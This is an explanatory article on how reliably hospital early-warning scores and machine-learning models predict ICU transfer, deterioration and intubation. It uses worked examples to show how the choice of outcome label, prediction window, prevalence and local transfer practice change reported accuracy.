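# How reliable are hospital early-warning models for ICU transfer and intubation?

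## What does a hospital early-warning model do, and how is it judged?

A hospital early-warning model is a rule or statistical model that uses a ward patient's recorded data to score the risk that the patient will soon get worse. Clinicians call this "deterioration", by which they usually mean transfer to the intensive care unit (ICU), cardiac arrest or death. Some models focus on intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube. Nurses added up the early scores on paper charts at the bedside. Many hospitals now calculate scores in the electronic health record (EHR), which holds vital signs, laboratory results, orders, notes and patient movements. The software alerts staff when a patient's score crosses a threshold.

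### Why deterioration goes unnoticed

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate. *Prognostic accuracy of the Hamilton Early Warning Score (HEWS)* gives 3–9%, counting any clinical or biochemical sign of worsening as deterioration.

Ward nurses look after more patients than recovery-unit nurses do, and in Western hospitals they usually take vital signs by hand every four to six hours. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* describes two Cleveland Clinic studies that measured what happens between these checks. Sun and colleagues continuously monitored patients recovering from surgery. A fifth of them had blood oxygen below 90% for at least ten minutes of every hour, and the nurses' routine checks missed 90% of these episodes. Turan and colleagues found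 long spells of low blood pressure in about a fifth of ward patients, and routine checks missed about half of the episodes. Other hospitals have recorded much less abnormal time than Sun's group did, so the Cleveland figures may be at the high end.

Warning signs often appear early enough for staff to act if they notice them. According to *Initiatives to detect and prevent death from perioperative deterioration*, a simple score of vital signs is already raised a day before ICU admission and climbs as the admission approaches.

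The harm caused by the delay is harder to measure. *Delayed Admission to the Intensive Care Unit and Mortality* collects studies comparing patients who reached the ICU late with patients admitted directly, and their results conflict. Molina and colleagues (2014) found hospital mortality of 32.2% in the late group and 27.0% in the direct group. O'Callaghan and colleagues (2012) found 36.2% and 32.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These comparisons also do not separate the harm of waiting from other differences between patients who go straight to intensive care and those who get worse later.

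After an alert, staff can repeat the vital signs, call a doctor, start treatment or move the patient to a unit with continuous monitoring. Many hospitals also have a rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to the ward when a patient is getting worse. According to the Hamilton study, the evidence on these teams is favourable for preventing cardiac arrests and easing ICU admission, but unclear on hospital mortality. *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses* describes how critical-care nurses at Yale New Haven Hospital receive the alert on their phones, look through the record and assess the patient as needed. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert at Stanford that goes to both the nurse and the physician, who then hold a short structured meeting and work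 through a checklist. An alert can help staff detect a problem sooner, but it does not help if they then treat the problem badly.

### Two families of score

Staff can work out a point score by hand by taking a few bedside measurements, looking up the points for each value in a table and adding them. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) gives 0 to 3 points each for systolic blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness (*Performance of Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS)*). *Validation of a modified Early Warning Score in medical admissions*, an early test of MEWS, covered 709 emergency admissions to one British hospital unit in March 2000.

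The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) followed in 2012, and its revision, NEWS2, in 2017. Both add oxygen saturation, plus 2 points for any patient on supplemental oxygen, so the total runs from 0 to 20. NHS England now requires NEWS2 in ambulance services and acute hospitals, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*. The points rest largely on judgement. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes how a working group reviewed the weightings in existing scores and adjusted them by clinical opinion. The group then used data to set the alert thresholds, based on how often each would trigger an alert and how well it predicted death in hospital.

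A point score changes only when someone takes new measurements, and the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) bases how often to take them on the score. A patient scoring 0 needs a check at least every 12 hours, a patient scoring 1 to 4 every four to six hours, and a patient scoring 5 or 6 every hour. A patient scoring 7 or more needs continuous monitoring.

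The other family draws on many more entries in the EHR, usually with weights that developers estimate from the records of past patients. Three such models recur in the literature:

- The Epic Deterioration Index, from the EHR vendor Epic, is an ordinal logistic regression: a weighted sum of 31 measures, converted into a probability for outcomes ranked by severity. It produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Epic trained it to predict ICU transfer, a rapid response call or a resuscitation call within 12 hours, or death within 38 hours.
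- The Rothman Index starts at 100 and falls as a patient's values depart from those that carry the least risk. Fitzpatrick, Guck and Van de Louw (2018), in *Impact of Rothman index on delay of ICU transfer*, list 26 clinical, laboratory and nursing variables and a floor of −91. A low score is therefore the bad one. The index updates in real time, as *The Rothman Index predicts unplanned readmissions to intensive care* notes.
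- eCARTv5 feeds 97 inputs, including trends, into gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained it on 901,491 admissions to predict ICU transfer or ward death within 24 hours. It rescores the patient whenever a new observation enters the record, and in live testing the median stay had 74 observations.

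Scores that use more inputs do not always perform better. Edelson's group, some of whom work for eCART's maker, compared six scores at Yale. eCART performed best, but NEWS outperformed the Epic index despite using fewer inputs.

### One patient, from ward to ICU

This example follows an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia who moves from the emergency department to a medical ward at 18:00 on Monday. She is alert and breathing room air. The table gives her first three sets of vital signs. After the third, her nurses check her every hour, and at 20:00 on Tuesday her doctors move her to the ICU.

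| Time | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Pulse | Temperature (°C) | NEWS2 | Time to ICU transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 18:00 | 18 | 97% | 128 | 84 | 37.2 | 0 | 26 hours |
| Tuesday 06:00 | 21 | 96% | 122 | 94 | 37.8 | 3 | 14 hours |
| Tuesday 12:00 | 23 | 94% | 108 | 104 | 38.4 | 6 | 8 hours |

At noon on Tuesday she gets 2 points for her breathing rate and 1 each for oxygen, blood pressure, pulse and temperature. Her total of 6 is above the NEWS2 threshold of 5 for an urgent review, so this is her first alert.

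Each row is one prediction. The *observation window* is the period of past data the model uses to make it. NEWS2 uses only the latest set of measurements. eCARTv5 also uses earlier data, such as the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours. For a prediction at noon on Tuesday, that would include any breathing rates the emergency department recorded after noon on Monday.

The *prediction horizon* is the period after a prediction within which the event must happen for the case to count as positive. The *label* is the recorded event that makes a case positive, here the transfer to the ICU. With a 24-hour horizon, both of Tuesday's predictions are positive cases, and Monday's is negative because the transfer came 26 hours after it. If she had scored 5 on Monday evening, the alert would have counted as false, even though she was later transferred to the ICU. The *lead time* is the time from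 the first alert to the event, which is eight hours in this example.

With the alert threshold at 5, the model correctly gave no alert on Monday. On Tuesday, it failed to alert for a positive case at 06:00 and correctly alerted for one at noon.

### Measuring accuracy

*Sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that trigger an alert, which is one of two for this patient. *Specificity* is the share of negative cases that do not trigger one. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts followed by the event, so it is the measure a nurse is most likely to notice during a shift.

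All of these measures depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 3 would have caught the woman at 06:00, but it would also have triggered alerts for many patients who would never have needed the ICU. At Stanford, Gallo and colleagues set the Epic index to alert at 65 because an earlier validation had found that PPV and sensitivity were both 20% at that threshold. This means that one in five alerts came before an event, and the model missed four in five events.

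Two further measures summarize performance across all thresholds. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is the area under a plot of PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall).

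The difference between them matters because deterioration is uncommon. Suppose a model with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity makes 10,000 predictions on each of two groups of patients. The event's *prevalence*, the share of predictions it follows, is 1% in one group and 4% in the other.

| | 1% prevalence | 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 100 | 400 |
| True alerts (60% of positive cases) | 60 | 240 |
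| Negative cases | 9,900 | 9,600 |
| False alerts (5% of negative cases) | 495 | 480 |
| PPV | 60 of 555, or 11% | 240 of 720, or 33% |

The model is the same and only the population differs, yet in one group staff answer about nine alerts for each real event and in the other three. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An alert multiplies the odds of the event by the sensitivity divided by the false-alert rate, here 0.60 ÷ 0.05 = 12. Odds of 1 to 99 become 12 to 99, and odds of 4 to 96 become 48 to 96, or 1 to 2.

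The 1% column is close to ordinary ward conditions. For a NEWS of 5 or more, Edelson and colleagues measured 51.5% sensitivity, 94.5% specificity and a PPV of 9.5%, which together imply that the event followed about 1.1% of scores. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* lists PPVs for the Epic index ranging from 6% at Yale to 74% in a study confined to COVID-19 patients. The PPV was higher in the COVID-19 study because the event was much more common there. That study also used a higher alert threshold, 69 against 41, but by the sensitivity and specificity in the same review, an alert multiplied the odds of the event by only about 2, against more than 5 at Yale.

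AUROC does not show this effect because it compares positive and negative cases in pairs, regardless of how many there are of each. The model in the table would have the same AUROC in both groups if the distribution of scores among positives were the same in both, and likewise among negatives. AUPRC does depend on prevalence, and a model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to it, 0.01 in one group and 0.04 in the other. An AUPRC therefore means little unless the prevalence is reported with it.

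*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the event. A model that doubled every patient's risk would still rank patients in the right order and keep its AUROC, but its percentages would be misleading. Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, reviewed 95 articles and found that 82% of validations assessed how well a score separated patients who deteriorated from those who did not, while only 15% assessed calibration. Point scores such as NEWS2 must first be converted to probabilities by working out how often patients with each score deteriorate. More recently, Churpek and colleagues compared expected with observed deterioration rates when they tested eCARTv5 on live data.

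### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Even with the formula and threshold fixed, testers make four choices that change a model's results, as the case of the woman with pneumonia shows.

The Epic index and eCARTv5 were trained to predict different events. A patient whose doctors call the rapid response team and then treat her on the ward counts as a positive case under the Epic index's training label but as a negative one under eCARTv5's, which requires ICU transfer or death.

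The length of the prediction window affects which scores count as misses. With a 12-hour window, the score of 3 at 06:00 on Tuesday is no longer a miss, because the transfer came 14 hours later. With a 48-hour window, Monday's score of 0 becomes a miss. Among the studies that developed scores, Gerry and colleagues found windows from 12 hours to 30 days, and some that ran to the end of the hospital stay.

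**Sampling.** At the *observation level*, which counts every prediction in the table separately, the model caught one of two positive cases, a sensitivity of 50%. At the *encounter level*, which counts her stay once by its highest score, the model caught her, so its sensitivity for this patient is 100%.

Specificity and AUROC depend on which patients are in the test. Adding a thousand healthy young adults recovering from minor surgery, nearly all of whom score 0 throughout, would raise both figures, though the model would handle the woman with pneumonia exactly as before. Readers therefore need to know who was in the test to interpret either figure, but in 39% of the validations that Gerry's group reviewed, the published article left out key details of the patients.

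## What counts as deterioration when ICU transfer is the label?

A transfer to intensive care is a decision that depends mainly, but not only, on how ill the patient is. Suppose the ICU had been full at 20:00 on Tuesday, and doctors had treated the woman with pneumonia on the ward, where she recovered. Her vital signs up to that evening would have been the same, but both of Tuesday's predictions would have counted as negative cases and the noon alert as a false alarm.

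A patient who goes to the ICU in one hospital might go to a step-down unit in another, with closer monitoring than a ward but less support than an ICU. Whether that move counts as a transfer depends on how the hospital classes its beds. Or she might stay on the ward because she had already agreed with her doctors that she did not want intensive care. These differences affect a model trained on transfers, because training raises scores for patients whom staff moved and lowers them for similar patients whom staff kept on the ward.

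### How far admission depends on the hospital

The cleanest evidence comes from hospitals whose ICUs were sometimes full. In *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018) followed 12,380 ward patients whom critical care staff had assessed in 48 NHS hospitals. They recorded how many critical care beds were free at the time of each assessment, counting both intensive care beds and high-dependency beds (the British equivalent of step-down beds).

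| Free beds | Patients | Average illness score | Assessor recommended critical care | Admitted within a week | Died without critical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 10,039 | 15.2 | 37.2% | 37.6% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 1,353 | 15.1 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 5.8% |
| 0 | 988 | 15.2 | 35.8% | 25.0% | 9.3% |

Patients were equally ill whether or not the unit was full, and assessors recommended critical care about equally often, but staff admitted a third fewer patients when it was full. Among patients recommended for critical care, the share who never got a critical care bed rose from 25% to 50%. A model that uses only vital signs and laboratory results cannot account for whether a bed was free.

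Bed supply makes a similar difference between hospitals. *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* (2015) compared four ICUs that rarely turned patients away for lack of a bed with six that did so more often. The first group admitted 80.1% of the patients considered, and the second admitted 61.6%. The first group also took a larger share of both the least and the most severely ill patients, so transfer to those units covered a wider range of illness.

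Even for ventilated patients, who should be the clearest cases of deterioration, ICU admission can depend heavily on the hospital. *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission* (2024) covers 83,346 ventilated patients in 546 Japanese hospitals, and the share admitted to an ICU ranged from 0 to 100% across hospitals. Most of the hospitals had no ICU beds, and those hospitals treated a quarter of the patients. Adjusting for patient characteristics barely reduced the variation, whereas adjusting for hospital characteristics removed most of it. A label based on ICU transfer would count every ventilated patient who stayed in a hospital without an ICU and survived as not having deteriorated.

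Japan is an extreme example, but the variation is large elsewhere too. Among 15 million US hospital stays in *Risk of Death Influences Regional Variation in Intensive Care Unit Admission Rates* (2016), ICU admission ranged from 8.2% to 49.3% between regions. The researchers standardized those rates for age, sex, race and socioeconomic status but not for severity, so differences in illness may explain some of the gap. The rates also include patients who never passed through a ward. Ward-to-ICU transfer rates vary too, from 1.3% to 5.5% across seven Yale campuses. For ICU readmission, *Predictors of and hospital-level variation in intensive care unit readmissions in Japan* (2025) reports that two similar patients in two randomly chosen hospitals could face nearly a twofold difference in risk.

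Ward shortages can also increase transfers. Hospital staff interviewed for *Applying journey mapping and human-centered design to improve critical care delivery* (2025) described colleagues sending patients to the ICU who had respiratory failure but were not critically ill. Wards were short of nurses, respiratory therapists and beds, and staff worried that nobody there would notice if these patients got worse.

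Transfer is the right label for a manager forecasting how many ICU beds the hospital will need tomorrow, because local transfer habits affect that number too. But it doesn't directly measure which patients are getting sicker, which is what a nurse may want to know.

### One model, identical patients, two transfer rules

Two hypothetical hospitals have identical groups of 1,000 ward patients. In each, 20 patients are severely ill and will need a ventilator or drugs to support their blood pressure, 40 are moderately ill and need closer watching, and 940 are stable. Both hospitals run the same model at the same threshold. It alerts for 16 of the severely ill, 20 of the moderately ill and 47 of the stable patients, for a total of 83 alerts.

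Hospital A has a large ICU and sends both moderately and severely ill patients there. Hospital B sends moderately ill patients to a step-down unit and only severely ill patients to the ICU. Each hospital then tests the same model against its own ICU transfers.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| ICU transfers | 60 | 20 |
| Alerts followed by transfer | 36 of 83 | 16 of 83 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% |
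| Specificity | 95% | 93% |
| PPV | 43% | 19% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.87 |

(For a simple yes-or-no alert, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

The model has a higher AUROC at Hospital B, but its PPV is more than twice as high at Hospital A. It alerted for the same patients at both hospitals, so the differences come entirely from whether staff transferred 40 moderately ill patients to the ICU. A new model trained on Hospital A's records would give those 40 patients higher scores than one trained on Hospital B's.

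### Death, cardiac arrest and transfer as separate labels

Churpek, Yuen and Edelson (2013), in *Predicting clinical deterioration in the hospital*, tested how much the label matters. They studied 59,643 ward patients from one academic hospital, who had 109 cardiac arrests, 291 deaths and 2,638 ICU transfers. Using part of the data, they built four logistic regression models from vital signs and demographic details to predict events within 24 hours, one for each type of event and one for the combination. They then tested every model on every event in the remaining patients.

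| Event in the test | AUROC across the models |
|---|---|
| Death | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| ICU transfer | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Death was the easiest event to predict and ICU transfer the hardest. The event a model was built to predict made little difference to how well it predicted transfers, with results differing by only 0.03. It made more difference for deaths, but the researchers still judged that the models performed similarly on each event.

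The likely reason is that the models share their inputs, and the same abnormal values come before all three events. Fast breathing and low blood pressure raise the risk of death, arrest and transfer. A model built on deaths may give these signs more weight than a model built on transfers, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and two models that weight the same signs in roughly the same proportions will rank patients in roughly the same order. The rows of the table differ because the patients who had each event differed. Vital signs were most abnormal before death, so those patients were easy to identify. Patients transferred for reasons other than abnormal vital signs may have looked much like those who stayed. Similar AUROCs do not prove that the models flagged the same people, and the 109 arrests, split between building and testing the models, are a small sample.

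ICU transfer can be easier to predict than cardiac arrest. In *Detecting Deteriorating Patients in the Hospital* (2021), Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues tested HAVEN on 266,295 admissions to four British hospitals. HAVEN is a gradient-boosted model that uses laboratory results, past diagnoses and frailty as well as vital signs. Over 24 hours, its AUROC was 0.921 for unplanned ICU admission and 0.807 for cardiac arrest. However, the researchers trained HAVEN on a label made up mostly of ICU admissions and excluded ICU admissions within 24 hours of surgery. Either choice could have raised its AUROC for ICU admission.

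### Why the commonest event dominates a composite

Developers often combine several events into one label, called a composite, because rare events give them too few cases to learn from. The result mostly reflects the commonest event. In the 2013 data, ICU transfers made up 2,638 of 3,038 events, or 87%. If a model faces one fixed set of negative cases, its AUROC on the composite is the average of its AUROCs on the separate events, weighted by their shares of the positive cases. Take a model with an AUROC of 0.70 for transfer, 0.80 for death and 0.75 for arrest:

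0.868 × 0.70 + 0.096 × 0.80 + 0.036 × 0.75 = 0.71

Even if the model predicted cardiac arrests perfectly, its AUROC for the composite outcome would rise only to 0.72. Readers would therefore learn almost nothing from an AUROC for "ICU transfer, cardiac arrest or death" about how well a model predicts cardiac arrest and death, the two events that matter most to patients.

Adding rapid response calls to the label makes it depend even more on staff behaviour. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* (2023) describes a model that uses messages between hospital staff to predict a composite of rapid response calls, ICU transfers and cardiac arrests. Of the 6,214 hospital stays with an event, 66.3% were positive because someone had called the rapid response team, 28.2% because of an ICU transfer and 5.5% because of a cardiac arrest, so the model learned mainly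 to predict rapid response calls.

Sometimes a model is tested on different events from those it was trained on only because of record-keeping. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* tested the Epic index on mechanical ventilation, ICU transfer and death because the study hospitals did not record the rapid response and resuscitation calls in the index's training label in an extractable form.

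### Patients who die under palliative care

Some patients die on the ward because they and their doctors have decided against intensive care. Their vital signs are often very abnormal and their scores very high. If death is part of the label, such a patient counts as a success for the model, although no alert could have changed the outcome. If the label is ICU transfer alone, the same patient counts as a false alarm, and the model is trained to rate patients with those vital signs as low risk.

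These patients are too common to ignore. Harris and colleagues excluded 2,555 of the 18,122 ward assessments they collected (14%) because the patient had an order limiting treatment. Even among the patients they included, about half of the deaths in the first week happened on the ward without critical care.

In the Epic validation, researchers dropped any event that came after an order for comfort care. That removes expected deaths, but it also removes patients who got worse and whose families chose comfort care as a result. Some of those patients might have benefited from an earlier warning. Other researchers exclude patients who are receiving only comfort care from the start, which works if the hospital records such decisions reliably. Pimentel and colleagues found that the electronic coding of treatment limits varied too much between hospitals for HAVEN to use it.

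Without that information, a model can use age as a stand-in for the missing decision. In HAVEN's data, the chance of a cardiac arrest or ICU transfer fell on average after the age of 80. Harris and colleagues found that assessors were less likely to recommend critical care for patients over 80 than for equally ill younger patients (odds ratio 0.61). Many of those decisions were probably right for the patient, but a model trained on them will tend to give a very old patient a lower score than a younger one with the same vital signs, and a nurse could easily take the lower score to mean that the older patient is safer. Pimentel's group added frailty and existing illnesses to HAVEN partly to reduce this bias, and reported that predicted risks varied widely among patients over 80.

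Even whether a death counts as in-hospital depends on local custom. At the Thai hospital in *Prognostic Accuracy of Screening Tools for Clinical Deterioration in Adults* (2024), staff commonly discharge dying patients who want to die at home, so the researchers counted deaths within a day of enrolment even when the patient had already left.

### Labels built from treatment and physiology

Deterioration can be defined without the transfer decision, by recording what happened to the patient's body and what treatment followed, whichever bed the patient was in. In 2021 a panel of US clinicians, researchers and patient representatives tried to agree on such a definition through three rounds of questionnaires. An item needed the support of 75% of the panel. ICU transfer passed the first round with 81%, but members commented that practice varied too much between clinicians. When the organizers held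 a second vote, support fell to 42%.

The outcome was the Adult Inpatient Decompensation Event (AIDE), which occurs when a patient is put on a ventilator, has an oxygen saturation of 85% or lower, or receives vasopressors or inotropes, drugs that raise blood pressure or strengthen the heartbeat. In the two-hospital example, the 20 severely ill patients would be the positive cases in both hospitals, and the model would get identical results.

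A test of the AIDE criteria at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania covered 1,019 ward patients for whom staff had called the rapid response team. Within 24 hours, 50% went to the ICU and 40% met an AIDE criterion. Meeting a criterion was associated with 4.1 times the odds of dying within a week, and ICU transfer with 2.7 times the odds. The confidence intervals overlap, so AIDE may not be much better than ICU transfer at identifying the patients in most danger. The test did not include patients for whom nobody had called the team.

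Shashikumar, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model*, built the first prediction model on these criteria. Their neural network, DETERIO, reads 129 variables and updates every hour. They gave each event points:

- 3 points for vasopressors or inotropes
- 3 points for severe hypoxaemia (very low blood oxygen) or mechanical ventilation
- 1 point for ICU transfer
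- 1 point for death in hospital

The network learns to estimate how many more points a patient will receive. It is trained by temporal-difference learning, which moves each hour's estimate towards the next hour's, so that estimates made at the early signs come to reflect later events. In testing, a patient with 3 or more points counts as a positive case. Transfer and death together add only 2 points, so every positive patient must have met at least one AIDE criterion.

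On 13,750 later admissions to the same two San Diego hospitals, DETERIO had an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.721 for the Epic index. Sensitivity was 45.5% for DETERIO and 30.0% for the Epic index, and PPV was 20.5% and 16.1%. DETERIO had an advantage in this comparison because its developers trained it on this label at these hospitals, while Epic trained its index on other events elsewhere. Three of DETERIO's developers co-founded a start-up that sells decision-support tools.

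The label has gaps. Its developers note that a patient who goes to the ICU and dies there without a ventilator, severe hypoxaemia or vasopressors counts as a negative case. Some patients with brain injuries or strokes could fall into this group, and the expert panel had also worried about missing neurological emergencies. The most common event dominates here too. In the later admissions, 661 patients met the breathing criterion and 89 met the vasopressor criterion, so at least 88% of the positive cases had a breathing problem. AIDE also still depends partly on staff decisions, because doctors decide when to start a ventilator or a vasopressor, and intubation practice varies locally.

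### Asking reviewers what the patient needed

A more labor-intensive approach is to have doctors read the records. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Churpek, 2026), physicians at four US health systems reviewed 3,995 hospital stays in which the patient's eCART score had reached the top 5%. They judged whether the patient had deteriorated and, if so, which treatments were lifesaving. A treatment counted even if the patient died before receiving it, so the label could include care that staff had failed to give.

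The reviewers found true deterioration in 2,480 stays (62%). The rest were false alarms, such as a heart rate that jumped when the patient got out of bed. Of the patients who did deteriorate, 721 (29%) went to the ICU after the alert and 357 died in hospital. At least 1,402 (57%) neither went to the ICU nor died, so their alerts would count as false if the label were transfer or death. A PPV based on that label can therefore make a model look much less useful than it is, if the reviewers' judgments of deterioration are right.

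The reviewers could read notes written after the alert, so they knew how each case had turned out. They looked only at patients whom eCART had flagged, so the review does not show how many deteriorating patients eCART missed. Staff also sometimes knew about the deterioration before a true alert. At the health system that supplied the test cases, 72% of the patients who needed antimicrobials and 12% of those who needed drugs to support blood pressure had received some before the score rose.

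The researchers also used the reviewed charts to train several types of model to predict which treatment a patient needs, with 1,858 stays for training and 622 from another health system for testing. The average AUROC was 0.866 for drugs that correct heart rhythm and 0.823 for transfusion, but only 0.671 for a ventilator and 0.669 for blood-pressure drugs, the two treatments in the AIDE criteria. The researchers suggest that some needs are clear from the EHR, as a fast heart rate is, while others depend on X-rays or a physical examination that the models did not have. The drawback of this approach is that physicians had to review thousands of records by hand to get 1,858 training cases, whereas HAVEN's developers could use 230,415 admissions without chart review.

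### Aiming for deterioration that staff can reverse

Pimentel and colleagues developed HAVEN to predict which patients might have a different outcome if staff were alerted. Hospitals don't record "reversible deterioration", so they used cardiac arrest or unplanned ICU admission as a proxy. They deliberately left out deaths. They cite an estimate that only 3.6% of hospital deaths in the United Kingdom are avoidable, so a model trained to predict death would mostly identify patients who could not be saved.

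With this label, HAVEN had an AUROC of 0.901 over 24 hours. The next best score, the laboratory-based LAPS-2, had 0.863, and NEWS had 0.842. At thresholds where one in ten alerted patients had an event, HAVEN caught 42% of events up to 48 hours ahead and LAPS-2 caught 22%. Pimentel's group acknowledge that part of this lead may come from the label, because LAPS-2 was designed to predict death.

HAVEN's label again makes the outcome depend on the hospital, because it includes ICU admission. The developers say admission is affected by clinicians' experience, their view of whether the patient would benefit and the number of free beds. Coding also affects the label. At one of the four hospitals, a centre for cancer and kidney care, surgeons routinely send some stable patients to the ICU after an operation, and the hospital codes these admissions as unplanned. When the developers counted admissions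 that followed surgery, every score performed worse, with the largest drop at that hospital.

### A separate model for each reason

A single ICU-transfer label combines patients with many different illnesses. At the University of Virginia, five clinicians read the charts of 457 patients who got worse and went to the ICU from a 73-bed heart ward between 2013 and 2015. They sorted the transfers into seven reasons, such as breathing problems, infection, bleeding and heart failure. Researchers then built one logistic regression model for each reason and one for all the transfers, and compared them with NEWS.

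The average AUROC was 0.63 for NEWS, 0.72 for the general model and 0.78 for the single-target models. Low sodium and low blood pressure were warning signs for heart failure transfers but not for the others. The bleeding model reached 0.78 for bleeding but no more than 0.6 for any other reason. The general model did about as well as the specialized ones for infection and breathing problems, the most common reasons for transfer, but worse for rarer emergencies. This is to be expected, since most of its training cases were infections and breathing problems.

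Building a separate model for each transfer reason takes more cases than most hospitals have, and someone has to read the charts to identify the reasons. The 457 transfers came from one specialized ward and were divided among seven reasons, so some of the models are based on few patients, and the gain from 0.72 to 0.78 needs confirmation elsewhere. Staff also cannot watch seven scores for each patient, so the Virginia group suggested running all the models and showing clinicians a single summary score.

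Reading the charts let reviewers discard ICU transfers that were not due to clinical deterioration, which made up half of transfers in the same group's earlier work. But the label still leaves out patients who got just as sick and stayed on the ward, because the reviewers read only the charts of transferred patients.

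## How well can intubation be predicted?

Clinicians intubate a patient by passing a tube through the mouth or nose into the windpipe, usually so that a ventilator can take over breathing. Some patients need the tube because their lungs are failing, and others because they are too drowsy to keep their airway clear.

Intubating in a hurry is risky. The tube can go into the gullet by mistake, stomach contents can enter the lungs, and blood pressure or oxygen can fall far enough to stop the heart. Complications cause a cardiac arrest in 2–4% of emergency intubations, according to *External validation of a novel signature of illness in continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* (Callcut, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Waiting too long to intubate is also associated with higher mortality, but a ventilator can injure the lungs of a patient who could have managed without one.

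With enough notice, staff can treat the cause, try other breathing support, or intubate calmly with the right team and drugs ready. In *Can we predict the future of respiratory failure prediction?* (Pearce, Nemati and colleagues, 2025), most of the expert panel thought 12 to 24 hours' warning would be useful.

### Who gets a tube depends on the doctor

Except in clear cases such as a blocked airway, doctors decide whether and when to intubate based on the individual patient, as Siu, Kwak and colleagues (2020) note in *Predicting the need for intubation in the first 24 h*. Suppose the woman with pneumonia keeps getting worse after she reaches the ICU. One doctor intubates her at midnight. Another gives her high-flow oxygen, a fast stream of warmed gas through wide nasal prongs, and by Thursday she is better. If a model that predicts intubation within 24 hours had alerted at noon on Tuesday,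 the alert would be correct under the first doctor and wrong under the second.

Doctors widely use alternatives to intubation, including mask ventilation, in which a machine pushes air through a tight-fitting mask. *Predicting invasive mechanical ventilation in COVID 19 patients* (Statlender, Shvartser and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which patients on high-flow oxygen or continuous mask pressure were less likely to need intubation than patients on ordinary nasal oxygen, with no difference in deaths. A hospital that uses more of either treatment will therefore record fewer intubations among equally ill patients.

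The pandemic also changed when doctors chose to intubate. *Optimizing Intubation Prediction in Pneumonia Patients* (Abdoli, Eini and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors disagreed about whether to intubate COVID-19 patients early and changed their thresholds when ventilators ran short, but it does not measure the shift. Differences between hospitals are easier to measure, though not to explain. In Callcut's data, doctors in San Francisco carried out 0.9 emergency intubations per 100 ICU days, compared with 2.1 and 2.8 in two groups of patients at the University of Virginia. Differences in how sick the patients were may explain some of the gap.

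### Removing planned intubations

Many intubations are for surgery and unrelated to deterioration. Developers have to remove these cases, but the record often does not give the reason for intubation.

Callcut and colleagues had two clinicians independently read the notes for every possible emergency intubation. They discarded intubations for endoscopy, radiology procedures and planned operations, leaving 240 events. This method is probably the most accurate and the slowest. Lam, Lu and colleagues (2024, *Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model*) automated the job for Vent.io, a model from the University of California San Diego, by deleting all data from 24 hours before surgery to 24 hours after it. This also removes any patient whose lungs fail in the day after an operation.

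APPROVE, the score in *Multicenter derivation and validation of an early warning score* (Dziadzko, Novotny and colleagues, 2018), counts a patient as positive only if they die or spend at least 48 hours on a ventilator. In the paper's 2013 data, hospital mortality was 33% among patients ventilated that long and 1.4% among those ventilated for less time, so the 48-hour cutoff separates two very different groups. But the rule counts a patient as negative if their lungs fail and they recover within two days, and as positive if they stay on the ventilator for three days after a planned operation.

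### Patients who die without a ventilator

Some patients decline intubation. Callcut et al., Lam et al. and Siu et al. excluded patients with orders against resuscitation or intubation. Statlender et al. included them so that their model would predict the medical need for a ventilator and leave the decision to doctors.

In their data, 235 of 881 COVID-19 patients with low blood oxygen died, and 168 of those 235 never went on a ventilator. If the label is ventilation, all 168 are negative cases, even though they may have needed a ventilator.

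The group also built a four-level risk rating, which counted patients who died without a ventilator as ventilated. Even so, only 95 patients received the highest rating. Doctors ventilated 73 of them, so at most 22 of the 168 patients who died unventilated can have received it. Some of the others may have died of something other than lung failure, but the model still seems to predict whom doctors ventilate better than who needs a ventilator.

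### Late and missing records

Staff handling an emergency may not chart it right away, and Pearce's panel warns that hospitals do not always record the time of intubation accurately. If a nurse records an intubation an hour late, the last hour of data labeled as before the event comes from a patient who is already on a ventilator. A model can easily detect this, which makes its accuracy and lead time look better than they are.

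The San Francisco data had reliable intubation times only for the 240 emergencies. For all other patients, Callcut's group inferred when they were on a ventilator from the breathing rates that respiratory therapists had copied from the machine. Most entries were less than six hours apart, and the group treated a gap of more than 16 hours as time off the ventilator.

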